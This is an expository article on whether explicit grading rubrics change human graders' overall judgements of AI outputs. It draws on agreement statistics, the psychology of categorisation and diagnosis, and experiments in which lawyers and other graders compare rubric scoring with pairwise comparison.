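# Do Explicit Grading Rubrics Change Graders' Overall Judgements of AI Outputs?

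## Rubrics, overall judgements and what would count as a change

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading work, usually with points or descriptions of levels for each criterion. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to grade language models' outputs. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord who has stopped replying. The answer is clear and friendly, and it sets out sensible steps, from a written demand to the small claims court. A grader gives it an overall score of eight out of ten. She then receives a rubric that awards two points each for explaining what evidence to collect, making clear which country's law applies, putting the steps in a workable order, giving the deadline for a claim, and being possible to follow without legal training. The answer mentions no country and no deadline, so she gives it points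 for only the other three items, a total of six.

The six is a sum, so it doesn't show that the rubric made her judge the answer more harshly. She may think exactly what she thought before. The question here is whether applying a rubric changes a grader's overall judgement or only gives new labels to a judgement she has already formed.

An overall judgement (or holistic judgement) is a single verdict on a whole output: a score, a pass or fail, or a preference. The eight is an overall judgement. A criterion score, or analytic score, is the mark on one item of the rubric, and the rubric total is the sum or average of the criterion scores under a fixed formula. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a typical formula. The paper presents software that runs rubrics with LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human graders. Each criterion has a value and a weight, and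 the weight can be negative for a fault. The total is the sum of value times weight, divided by the sum of the positive weights and kept between 0 and 1. Such a formula does not guarantee that the total will equal the grader's overall judgement. If the country and the deadline carried half a point each instead of two, the same ticks would give 6 out of 7, or about 8.6 out of ten.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs without scoring either. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scoring and pairwise comparison as the two dominant methods in current benchmarking, and adds that researchers rarely justify their choice between them. Researchers in this field use "rubric" loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows educational practice in listing a "holistic rubric", which yields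 one overall score, alongside analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no items. It then treats the holistic kind as a forerunner of rubrics proper. Here "rubric" always means separate written criteria.

Rubrics for AI outputs can be very long. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, grades each task on 105 to 126 criteria, most of which an AI judge checks. The construction records for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, cover 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks, about 31 per task, and 71 experts took part. Developers also train models on rubric scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) builds a reward from several weighted criteria, and treats the older method, in which a program checks an answer against a known correct one, as the special case with a single criterion. A model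 trained this way learns to satisfy whatever the criterion scores measure, even if they mostly restate graders' first impressions.

### Alteration, relabelling and compliance

The grader with the eight and the six may have overlooked the missing deadline at first, then realised while applying the criteria that a tenant who relied on the answer could lose the claim. If she now thinks the answer deserves a six, this is alteration, because applying the criteria has changed her overall judgement.

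She might instead have gone through the rubric with the eight still in mind. The answer does tell the tenant not to wait too long, so she awards the two points for the deadline, and the total comes to eight. This is relabelling, in which a grader fits the criterion scores to a verdict she already holds. (Psychologists call the influence of an overall impression on separate scores the halo effect.)

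The alternative is compliance, where she records the six because the form yields it but still thinks the answer is an eight. She would send it to a friend as readily as before.

Theories of how people categorize things, whether by likeness to a typical case (a prototype) or by stated rules, give some reason to expect one outcome over another. More important at this stage, the three outcomes produce different patterns in the data.

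| | Alteration | Relabelling | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Moves if the criteria push most graders the same way | Stays where it was | Reported average follows the rubric; private average stays |
| Ranking of outputs | Usually changes, unless graders become equally stricter or more lenient about everything | Stays | Reported ranking follows the rubric; private ranking stays |
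| Agreement between graders | Usually rises; can fall if graders read the criteria differently | Stays, for overall verdicts | Rises for reported scores; stays for private verdicts |
| A grader's own verdict, before and after | Changes, and the change holds when she answers privately | Stays, apart from noise | Stays in private, apart from noise |

Reported scores alone cannot show whether a rubric altered a grader's overall judgement or the grader merely complied with the rubric. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask for an overall judgement separately, in a form that the grader need not reconcile with her rubric total. Comparing only rubric totals before and after the criteria are revised is not enough.

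If a grader's verdict is the same before and after she uses the rubric, she may be relabelling, bending the criterion scores to fit her verdict. But the rubric may also list just the things she had already weighed, so that applying it honestly gives an eight again. A study can distinguish these explanations only with outputs where the criteria and the first impression conflict, such as a charming answer with no deadline in it.

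Graders often have reasons to comply. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* describes a system in which two judges rate every performance, a third steps in when they differ by more than one point, and judges who disagree too often may lose their place on the panel. Such judges are safer avoiding the extreme categories, since two ratings near the middle of the scale can hardly be far apart. Disagreement then falls without anyone seeing the performances differently. This argument is about incentives, so it should apply to any grading operation that checks its workers against one another. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, passes on a warning from the measurement literature that training judges until they are forced into consensus can make their ratings less independent and the resulting scores less valid.

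It is harder to tell with an LLM judge whether a rubric has altered its judgement or the judge is only complying with the rubric. A researcher can compare the model's verdicts with and without a rubric in the prompt, but it is unclear what would count as the model's private opinion.

### What agreement statistics can and cannot detect

Much of the case for rubrics rests on inter-rater agreement, which is how often different graders give the same verdict on the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders match. Chance matches can inflate this figure. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of outputs at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them on average.

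Kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain the numerator as the agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved and the denominator as the agreement beyond chance that perfect graders would achieve. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean that the graders matched less often than chance predicts.

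Rank correlation instead measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same outputs. Spearman's rho converts each grader's scores to ranks and correlates the ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of output pairs that the graders order alike minus the share they order oppositely. Both statistics run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If two graders rank five outputs identically except for swapping the top two, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8.

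Two graders can rank 100 outputs in exactly the same order, for a rank correlation of 1, and still disagree about which ones pass. If grader A passes the top 60 and grader B the top 80, they both pass the first 60 and both fail the last 20, so they agree on 80 outputs and differ on the 20 in between. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 for passes plus 0.4 × 0.2 for fails, or 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55, which is only moderate by common rules of thumb.

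Then someone gives them a rubric whose only effect is to set the pass mark so that the top 70 outputs pass. A now passes ten outputs she used to fail, and B fails ten he used to pass. They agree on every output, so kappa rises to 1. Neither grader's ranking has changed, and the average pass rate is still 70 per cent.

Twenty verdicts changed, and a shared pass mark may be all that matters to a company deciding which outputs to release. But the graders changed their standard while ranking the outputs as they had before. Higher agreement therefore does not show that graders see the outputs differently, and they may see them differently even when agreement is unchanged. For example, if a rubric persuades both graders to fail ten outputs they had both passed and pass ten they had both failed, each has changed her mind about twenty outputs, but kappa is the same.

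Stemler describes a judge who gives a 3 to every essay that a colleague gives a 1. The two judges use the scale differently, but the difference between their scores is perfectly predictable, so anyone can correct for it. Pass-or-fail verdicts hide this kind of pattern because they record only whether each output passed. With full scores or rankings, a researcher can see whether the passing threshold moved or the ranking of outputs changed.

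Rao and Callison-Burch report figures close to those in the invented case. They had two LLM judges grade the reports of three AI research systems on 931 yes-or-no criteria, and the judges agreed on 78.5 per cent of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.53. One judge was more lenient towards every system. Its average scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.81, and the other's from 0.58 to 0.69, though both put the systems in the same order. The gap in leniency is about ten percentage points, which makes at least ten points of disagreement unavoidable even if the judges are otherwise alike. So nearly half of the 21.5 points of disagreement may come from how strictly each judge grades. This estimate is rough because the published scores weight some criteria more than others. The rest looks like a real difference in ordering, since the judges' scores for individual questions correlated at between 0.54 and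 0.82.

Researchers can separate the two components with a statistical model when several raters have judged the same items. *How Well Do Raters Agree on the Development Stage of Caenorhabditis elegans?* does this for raters who sorted laboratory worms into stages of growth. Its model estimates how closely each rater's classifications follow the worms' true development, which reflects random error, and where each rater puts the boundaries between stages. A rubric could reduce a rater's random error or improve where the rater puts the boundaries.

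Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, which is a weakness when comparing grading with and without a rubric. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, worked through a model in which diagnosticians recognise 80 per cent of true cases and correctly clear 80 per cent of the others. Kappa is 0.36 if half the patients have the disorder and 0.17 if one in ten has it, although the diagnosticians' skill is the same. He concluded that very different ways of judging can produce the same kappa, so nobody can infer from kappa how the judgements were made. A rubric that makes graders stricter lowers the share of passes, and that alone can change kappa.

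As Yang and colleagues point out, graders may also agree with one another by converging on surface features that are only loosely connected with quality.

### Verdicts that change with no rubric

People change some of their verdicts on a second reading even without a rubric. This retest noise makes it hard to interpret what seems to be the most direct evidence that a rubric alters judgements, which is a grader giving one verdict before she sees the rubric and another afterwards.

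In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants were asked which of two AI answers to questions from their own chat histories they preferred overall. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs, or 68 per cent. They chose the same answer 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much" better, but only 59 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. About a third of the verdicts changed after three days, which is a lot, although ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

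The amount of noise in repeated judgements depends on the task and on what counts as a change. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a delay, no rating moved by more than one point, though even a one-point move can turn a pass into a fail if it crosses the pass mark. More detailed marking does not remove the problem either. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked errors in machine translations and returned to the same documents two months later. They marked any part of the same stretch of text again in only 30 per cent of cases.

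Agreement between graders can also change on a second pass. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was, and their scores on a subset of 250 texts were at first almost uncorrelated. When two of them scored the subset again, the correlation between their scores was 0.678. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had disagreed most. Chance alone would produce some of that change, because extreme disagreements are partly accidental and unlikely to recur. Familiarity with the texts may also have helped. If researchers had introduced a rubric between two such passes, they could not have told how much of the rise in agreement it caused.

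A before-and-after study therefore needs a randomly assigned comparison group that rereads the same outputs after the same delay but without a rubric. Suppose 40 per cent of verdicts change among graders who receive the rubric and 32 per cent change among those who only reread. The rubric then accounts for a net eight points, but without the comparison group a researcher would have attributed all 40 to it. The direction of the changes also helps to separate the rubric's effect from noise. Noise tends to move verdicts both ways, while a rubric that draws attention to missing deadlines should mostly lower them, and do so on the answers that lack a deadline.

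## How people categorise: typical cases, remembered cases and stated rules

Whether a rubric can change a grader's verdicts depends partly on how she reaches them without one. Passing or failing an answer means categorising it, like deciding that an animal is a bird or that a patient has mumps. Psychologists have argued for decades about how people do this. Some think people apply rules, while others think they compare the new case with a mental picture of the typical one, or with particular cases they remember.

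### Rules, prototypes and examples

The oldest account, the classical view, is that people carry around something like dictionary definitions. Every feature in the definition is necessary, and together the features are sufficient. Let x be 1 when an item has a given feature and 0 when it lacks it. An item then belongs to a category with n defining features only if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = n

A looser kind of rule requires any k of the n features, so the sum only has to reach k.

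LeBlanc's (2000) doctoral thesis on medical diagnosis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, reviews the findings that turned many psychologists against the classical view that things belong to a category because they meet its definition. When Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the features of various items in a category, they rarely named a feature that all the items shared. People also rated some members of a category as better examples than others, and gave the highest ratings to those with the most features in common with the rest. Under the classical view, every member would qualify equally. Some items are also hard to categorise, such as whether a rug is a piece of furniture, which is odd if people have a definition to check.

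Rosch and her colleagues proposed that the members of a category share a family resemblance. Each has features in common with some of the others, but no feature need run through them all. From the members they meet, people form a prototype, a summary of what is typical, and they judge a new item by how closely it matches. A simple version gives each feature a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and accepts an item if

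w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where t is a threshold.

Suppose a grader judges AI answers on accuracy, completeness, calibration (whether an answer is as confident as it should be), clarity and sources. In her own idea of a good answer, accuracy has a weight of 0.4, completeness and calibration 0.2 each, and clarity and sources 0.1 each, and an answer needs 0.7 to pass. A separate rule passes any answer that meets at least four of the five criteria. An answer that meets every criterion except accuracy passes under the rule but scores only 0.6 on her weights, so she would fail it. An answer that is accurate, complete and clear, but overconfident and without sources, scores 0.7 and passes on her weights, but fails under the rule because it meets only three criteria. If she used the rule instead of her own weights, both verdicts would change.

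Mathematically, the four-of-five rule is a weighted match in which every feature has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. A rubric that stated the grader's own weights would therefore reproduce her verdicts exactly, and nobody could tell from the verdicts alone whether she was following the rubric or her mental picture of a typical good answer. The difference is psychological, in whether she checks the stated features one at a time and adds them up or judges at once how close the answer is to that picture.

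On the remaining account, people form no summary. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) describe exemplar models, including one by Medin and Schaffer (1978), in which people store the examples they have met and classify a new object by its similarity to them. In Medin and Schaffer's version, the similarity between two items starts at 1. Each feature on which they differ multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, and the number is smaller for differences that matter more. The chance that a grader passes an answer is then

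P(pass) = Sp / (Sp + Sf)

where Sp is the answer's total similarity to the answers she remembers passing and Sf its total similarity to those she remembers failing.

Suppose a grader judges the same inaccurate answer by comparing it with the only two earlier answers she remembers. She passed one that met all five criteria, and failed one that was inaccurate and had no sources but met the other three. The new answer differs from the remembered pass only in accuracy and from the remembered fail only in sources. If a difference in accuracy multiplies similarity by 0.2 and a difference in sources multiplies it by 0.5, the chance of a pass is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. But people also remember details that appear in no rubric. The new answer might have the same friendly opening and neat layout as the remembered pass, while the remembered fail was a solid block of text. If that difference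 multiplies similarity by 0.3, the similarity to the fail drops to 0.15 and the chance of a pass rises to 57 per cent, even though the answer is no better on any of the five criteria.

Experiments have not settled whether people categorise using prototypes or remembered examples. According to LeBlanc, Posner and Keele (1968) taught people to classify patterns that were all distortions of an original. Although people had never seen the original, they later classified it more accurately than other new patterns, which suggests that they had formed a summary. But an exemplar model can produce the same result, because the original resembles many of the stored patterns. Some researchers have concluded that people keep both kinds of information.

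### Resemblance when people know the rule

A grader with a rubric has an explicit rule, so the most relevant experiments are those in which people know an adequate rule but resemblance to earlier cases could still mislead them. Allen and Brooks devised a well-known one in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991). Thibaut and Gelaes's *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (2006) describes and criticises it in detail. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of these features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practised on eight animals and then saw eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except that it had gained or lost its spots.

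For half of the twins, this changed the category. One practice animal had six legs, a round body and no spots, so it was a Digger. Its twin had spots and was therefore a Builder, though it looked almost exactly like a Digger the participants already knew. The other twins stayed in the same category as the animals they resembled. Someone who only applied the rule should have classified both kinds equally well, but Allen and Brooks's participants were slower or less accurate with the twins that had changed category.

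Thibaut and Gelaes pointed out that the rule itself might have made participants slower with the misleading twins, even if they remembered no earlier animals. If gaining or losing spots changes an animal's category, then only one of its other two features, legs and body, is a Builder feature. Someone who checks the features in the order stated, with spots last, has to check all three. For the twins that kept their category, either both or neither of those two are Builder features, so two checks are enough. These twins also included all the easiest animals, those with all three Builder features or none.

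To test this, Thibaut and Gelaes ran the task with 24 undergraduates, keeping the rule in view on a sheet of paper throughout. They moved spots to second place in the rule and compared the results with and without the easiest animals. With both problems under control, the effect of resemblance disappeared. It returned in another experiment, where the twins looked more alike. It also appeared when they split the animals into separate parts, although Brooks and his colleagues had thought that an animal had to look like a distinctive whole to bring an earlier one to mind. Thibaut and Gelaes concluded that resemblance interferes only when the new item closely matches an old one. A null result from 24 people can't rule out a small effect, but it suggests that people can mostly stick to a short rule that they can see.

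The effect can be much larger with realistic material. LeBlanc describes an experiment in which Allen, Norman and Brooks (1992) taught medical students the rules for diagnosing six skin diseases and then showed them 24 practice photographs. Students who had practised on a similar-looking case of the same disease diagnosed the test photograph correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who had practised on a similar-looking case of a different disease. Both groups had learned the same rules. The 47-point gap combines the help from a good match with the harm from a misleading one, so the misleading resemblance alone may have lowered accuracy by less than that. The students also had more room for error than people counting legs, because they had to decide whether a mark on the skin fitted the rule's description. A stranger's resemblance to someone the judge has met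 can also influence a decision about that stranger, even when the judge has relevant information to go on.

*Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006) comes closest to comparing people who count criteria with people who use them more loosely. Participants learned four species of imaginary animal, each with three characteristic features. A "ramus", for example, had a five-sided torso, a spotted tail and four legs. Every test animal had two features of one species and one of another, and the correct answer was the species with two. Before classifying an animal, participants rated how likely it was to belong to a species that the experimenter named. This was the correct species half the time and otherwise the one that matched the odd feature. After the test, the researchers grouped participants by how they described their strategy, and analysed 84 who said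 they had counted features and 42 who only listed the features they had used.

Naming the wrong species raised the rate at which listers chose it from about 18 to 28 per cent, and the rate at which counters chose it from about 5 to 8.5 per cent. The listers were also easier to mislead when the odd feature looked exactly as it had in training (a shift of 13.5 points) than when the researchers had tilted it (5.6 points). Tilting made no reliable difference to the counters. Hannah and Brooks think the listers were recognising particular legs they had seen before, whereas the counters were using the description "four legs", which fits familiar and unfamiliar legs alike.

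This suggests that counting protects against suggestion, but participants chose their own strategies, and careful people may be both more inclined to count and harder to mislead. The researchers also didn't teach the two-out-of-three rule during training, so a lister who relied on one familiar feature wasn't disobeying it. Hannah and Brooks doubt that many people would count outside the laboratory, where things seldom have exactly three relevant features. A grader with a rubric is better placed to count, because she has the list in front of her and instructions to add up the points.

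Some researchers think that people can use either method. In *A hybrid model of categorization*, Anderson and Betz built a computer model of the mind that combines two strategies, recalling stored examples and learning a rule plus its exceptions. The model reproduced people's response times, learning and generalisation from three earlier experiments. This makes it plausible that people switch between strategies, but a model that fits average behaviour does not show that a person can drop one when told to. Regehr and Norman (1996), cited by LeBlanc, suggested that doctors form their first ideas quickly by recalling similar patients, and may find prototypes more useful when they go through the findings systematically to confirm or reject an idea. By analogy, a grader might form a first impression from remembered answers and then use the rubric to check it.

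### How a verdict affects what people notice

Counting an animal's legs is easy, but a grader often has to decide whether a feature is there at all, and her overall impression may influence what she finds. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed medical students and experts head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, three quarters of them from textbooks, each showing a key sign of the illness. In the first experiment, participants suggested diagnoses for 15 cases three times: from a short case history, then with the photograph added, and finally with a written description of the signs in the photograph. The description improved both groups' accuracy by about 20 per cent, even though the signs were already clearly visible in the photographs.

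In the second experiment the researchers varied which diagnoses participants had in mind. According to LeBlanc, students evaluating the correct diagnosis reported 20 per cent more of the visible signs than students told to avoid any diagnosis. Students weighing five possibilities fell in between. (LeBlanc mentions only students here, but the published abstract says that experts benefited too.) Considering the correct diagnosis did not lead students to report more signs that are typical of the disease but were missing from the picture, so it seems to have helped them see what was there rather than made them readier to report any sign.

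The researchers also asked students to rate how likely particular signs were to be present, and the groups' ratings did not differ. Being asked directly about a sign had helped as much as having the right diagnosis in mind. This is perhaps the best reason in this literature to expect that a rubric can change a judgement. For example, a grader might notice a missing deadline only because a criterion mentions deadlines. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman report in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* that, without prompting, clinicians routinely mention fewer features of a case than they later agree are present.

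A wrong diagnosis can have the opposite effect. In her thesis, LeBlanc gave 20 second-year medical students and 20 family-medicine residents eight test photographs, each with a case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was correct for half the photographs and a plausible alternative for the other half. Participants then listed all the clinically important signs they could see. The table shows the share of possible signs they reported.

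| | Students: correct suggestion | Students: wrong suggestion | Residents: correct suggestion | Residents: wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the correct diagnosis, visible in the photograph | 49% | 35% | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Signs of the wrong diagnosis, absent from the photograph | 5.7% | 26.5% | 8.4% | 23.8% |

With the wrong diagnosis in mind, both groups missed real signs and reported others that weren't there. Some students who were thinking of liver cancer mistook a tan for jaundice, although the whites of the patient's eyes were still white. LeBlanc also measured how often people misread four real signs that resemble signs of the wrong disease. The swollen glands of mumps, for example, can look like the round "moon face" of Cushing's disease. Students misread these signs 2.5 per cent of the time with the correct suggestion and 32.5 per cent of the time with the wrong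 one. For residents the figure rose from 2.5 to 45 per cent, so six to eighteen months of further training did not obviously help. When Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1998) paired electrocardiograms with misleading case histories, cardiologists, residents and students all reported more features of the diagnosis that the history suggested.

LeBlanc's procedure probably exaggerates the effect, because she first asked participants to look for the features that would have led to the suggested diagnosis. Even so, participants given the wrong suggestion reported a larger share of the real signs than of the absent ones, so the photograph still affected what they reported. The suggestions also came from the experimenter, while a grader forms her own first impression. But people's own emerging opinions seem to have a similar effect. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information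 distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, call it a robust finding that decision makers interpret new information in favour of the judgement they are already forming, and earlier research had found this in physicians.

LeBlanc found that first impressions are hard to change. When she later suggested a competing diagnosis, participants did not reinterpret the signs they had already reported. If graders behave the same way, a rubric given after the first impression is less likely to change it. But first impressions can be useful. In another electrocardiogram study that LeBlanc describes, beginners who thought of a diagnosis before searching for features listed the features better and diagnosed more accurately than those who searched first. Those who searched first also picked up irrelevant features, which they then had to explain.

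### What to expect from a rubric

If graders can use rules as the classical view implies, a rubric should replace their overall impression whenever they can check each criterion separately and know how to combine the results. Verdicts should change where the rubric and the impression weigh things differently, as with the inaccurate answer that meets four criteria out of five. But a grader might change a verdict to comply with the rubric without changing their own opinion of the answer. Unlike graders, participants in the animal experiments had no separate opinion to give up, because a Builder is whatever satisfies the rule. The experiments therefore test whether people can follow a rule despite a misleading resemblance, but not whether following it changes their minds.

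If graders rely on a prototype, a rubric should change their judgement when it changes their picture of a good answer, either by adding a feature they had overlooked or by leading them to give accuracy more weight. When a criterion is hard to check, they are likely to score it by how close the answer as a whole seems to a good one, which would produce a halo effect in the criterion scores.

On the exemplar account, the leakage should depend on which answers a grader has seen before. An answer whose layout or phrasing resembles a remembered failure should lose points even on unrelated criteria. Thibaut and Gelaes's results suggest that the resemblance would have to be close, as it might be when one grader reads many answers from the same model. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of graders the same rubric but different practice examples. If the groups' verdicts on new answers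 differed systematically, the rubric would not have fully replaced comparison with remembered cases.

Vague criteria leave more room for leakage because the text of an answer gives weaker evidence of whether they are met. Suppose a grader likes an answer, and in her experience four out of five answers she likes are also clear. She then finds some clumsy passages, which are twice as common in unclear answers as in clear ones. The odds that the answer is clear fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so she still thinks it is probably clear (67 per cent) and awards the point. Now suppose that four out of five answers she likes also state the deadline. She searches for a deadline, which she would miss only one time in fifty if it were there, and finds none. The odds that the answer contains one fall from 4 to 1 to 0.08 to 1, or about 7 per cent, so she withholds the point even though she likes the answer.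 Leakage is harder still to avoid with "helpful", because deciding whether an answer is helpful is close to judging it overall again.

The grader can reasonably use her impression in this way, because good answers usually are clear. But if somebody adds up the criterion scores as though each were separate evidence, the same impression may count several times. Countable criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. The people who counted in Hannah and Brooks's study still moved a little towards the suggested species, and the doctors in the photograph experiments missed signs that other physicians had rated as unambiguous.

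Counting criteria can also keep a correct impression from affecting the verdict. A grader who strictly follows the four-of-five rule will pass the inaccurate answer. Another grader, annoyed by the error, may also mark the answer down for clarity, so it scores three out of five and fails. Her clarity score is wrong, but her verdict is better for anyone who would have relied on the answer.

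## Experiments on AI outputs graded with different instructions

If rubrics change how people judge AI outputs, graders given different instructions should reach different verdicts on the same outputs. Researchers have run several such experiments, usually to find out which instructions produce better evaluations. It is harder to tell from the results whether any grader changed her mind.

### Lawyers using rubrics and pairwise comparisons

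Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria, with a median of 12. Some criteria awarded points for substance, structure or style, and others deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

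To compare rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, the researchers needed outputs whose quality ranking they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by telling it how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance to show. They kept the differences subtle so that the comparisons would not be too easy. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the higher one only about two-thirds of the time.

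Each lawyer took the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. On one task she scored three outputs, one from each level, with the rubric. On the next she compared three outputs in pairs and chose the better one each time, with no option to call a tie.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the higher-level output won | 0.669 | 0.542 |
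| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Under the rubric, the output with the higher total wins, and a tie counts as half a win. The comparisons matched the intended order better than the rubric did on both measures and took less than half the time.

The gap looks much larger in the rank correlations than in the win rates because Yang and colleagues combined the judgements of about 17 lawyers on each task before ranking the three levels, which magnifies a small advantage. If 17 lawyers judge a pair independently, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time when each lawyer is right 66.9 per cent of the time, but only about 64 per cent of the time when each is right 54.2 per cent of the time. The results roughly follow this pattern. The combined comparisons put two levels in the intended order in 82 of 90 cases, and the averaged rubric scores did so in 51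 of 90. For a single lawyer, the advantage of comparing was about 13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 19).

### How much of the advantage came from length

The outputs Claude wrote when aiming for excellence were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have done well just by favouring long answers.

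To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude wrote a longer version of the weaker, intermediate one. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,600 words and the intermediate one 800, the new version had about 2,400. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3 per cent of these pairs, but now they chose it in only 43.7 per cent.

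The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the original advantage over chance that is associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the drop from 0.703 to 0.437, or 0.133, which leaves 0.070 for Q. L is therefore about 66 per cent of the advantage.

Suppose the same share of the lawyers' preference, 34 per cent, remains after correcting for length in the full set of comparisons. The lawyers' win rate of 0.669 is 0.169 above chance, and 34 per cent of that is about 0.057. The corrected win rate would then be roughly 0.557, close to the rubric's 0.542. This estimate is imprecise because the confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8 to 56.5 per cent, so the corrected win rate could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.60.

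Yang and colleagues did not correct the rubric figure for length in the same way, so their results also do not show that the two methods are equally good once length is taken out. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, which should help the rubric recover the intended order, but it also has more chances to contain a fault that loses points. Both effects appear when GPT-5.4 applies the rubrics. From the intermediate to the excellent outputs, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deduction rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly. Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. Nobody knows how the lawyers' rubric scores would have changed if the weaker outputs had been longer.

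A preference for longer answers is also not necessarily a mistake. Careful legal analysis needs space for exceptions and competing interpretations, so some of Claude's longer versions may have been better answers. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference hardly mattered, as lawyers chose the higher-level output 64.0 per cent of the time where it was smallest and 65.7 per cent where it was largest.

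### What the rubrics missed

The rubrics may also have done badly because they measured something other than the qualities Claude had varied. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities, usually completeness. If a criterion only requires an answer to mention a clause, an answer that interprets the clause more subtly gets no extra credit.

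The scores on individual criteria fit this explanation. An excellent and an intermediate output received the same mark on about three-quarters of the criteria that award points. The excellent output did better on 14.1 per cent and worse on 10.5 per cent. On a typical rubric of 12 criteria, the two outputs would therefore differ on only about three, and the excellent one would do better on those only 57 per cent of the time. Some of the cases where the intermediate output did better probably reflect differences between lawyers, because some comparisons are between one lawyer's marks for an excellent output and another's for an intermediate one.

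The intended order is open to question because it rests on what Claude did when told to be excellent. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience followed it less closely than others, with win rates of 0.557 for comparisons and 0.506 for rubrics. Those with three years or less had win rates of 0.746 and 0.649. Only three lawyers were in the least experienced group and seven in the most experienced, so the difference may be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also care about things that Claude did not vary, in which case their lower win rates would not be due to errors.

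The study gives some evidence against a simple form of relabelling, in which the lawyers using rubrics formed the same preferences as those comparing pairs and then fitted their criterion scores to these preferences. If they had done this, the rubric totals should have favoured the higher-level output about 67 per cent of the time, but they did so only 54 per cent of the time. The lawyers may still have fitted their scores to some other impression. A lawyer who reads one answer at a time may form a different view of it from one who sees it beside a longer answer.

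The evidence that using a rubric changes a grader's opinion is weaker still. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so there are no earlier and later verdicts to compare. The lawyers using rubrics also never said which output they thought was better overall, and their totals, such as the six for the tenancy answer, may not match their opinions. The experiment shows that the two methods can rank outputs differently, but not that applying a rubric changed any lawyer's opinion.

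### The same graders with two different rubrics

A small experiment with human graders comes closer to testing this, because the graders gave overall preferences and only the rubric changed. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two people with experience of evaluating language models to choose the better AI response in each of 100 pairs. Each used both human-written rubrics and rubrics written by Gemini, Google's language model. Their choices matched the reference answer 92 per cent of the time with the human rubrics and 61 per cent with Gemini's.

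With only two responses to choose from, a grader who was right with one rubric and wrong with the other must have changed her choice. The fall from 92 to 61 per cent means that at least 31 per cent of choices differed between the two conditions. The figure could be as high as 47 per cent if no grader made the same mistake under both rubrics.

In the chat-history study described earlier, participants reversed a similar share of their choices (32 per cent) without any rubric. But nothing pushed those reversals consistently towards wrong answers. Ordinary noise would make the graders unreliable under both rubrics, whereas here they were 31 points less accurate with one than with the other. With 100 pairs, this gap is at least five times its standard error. So the content of a rubric can affect which response people say is better overall.

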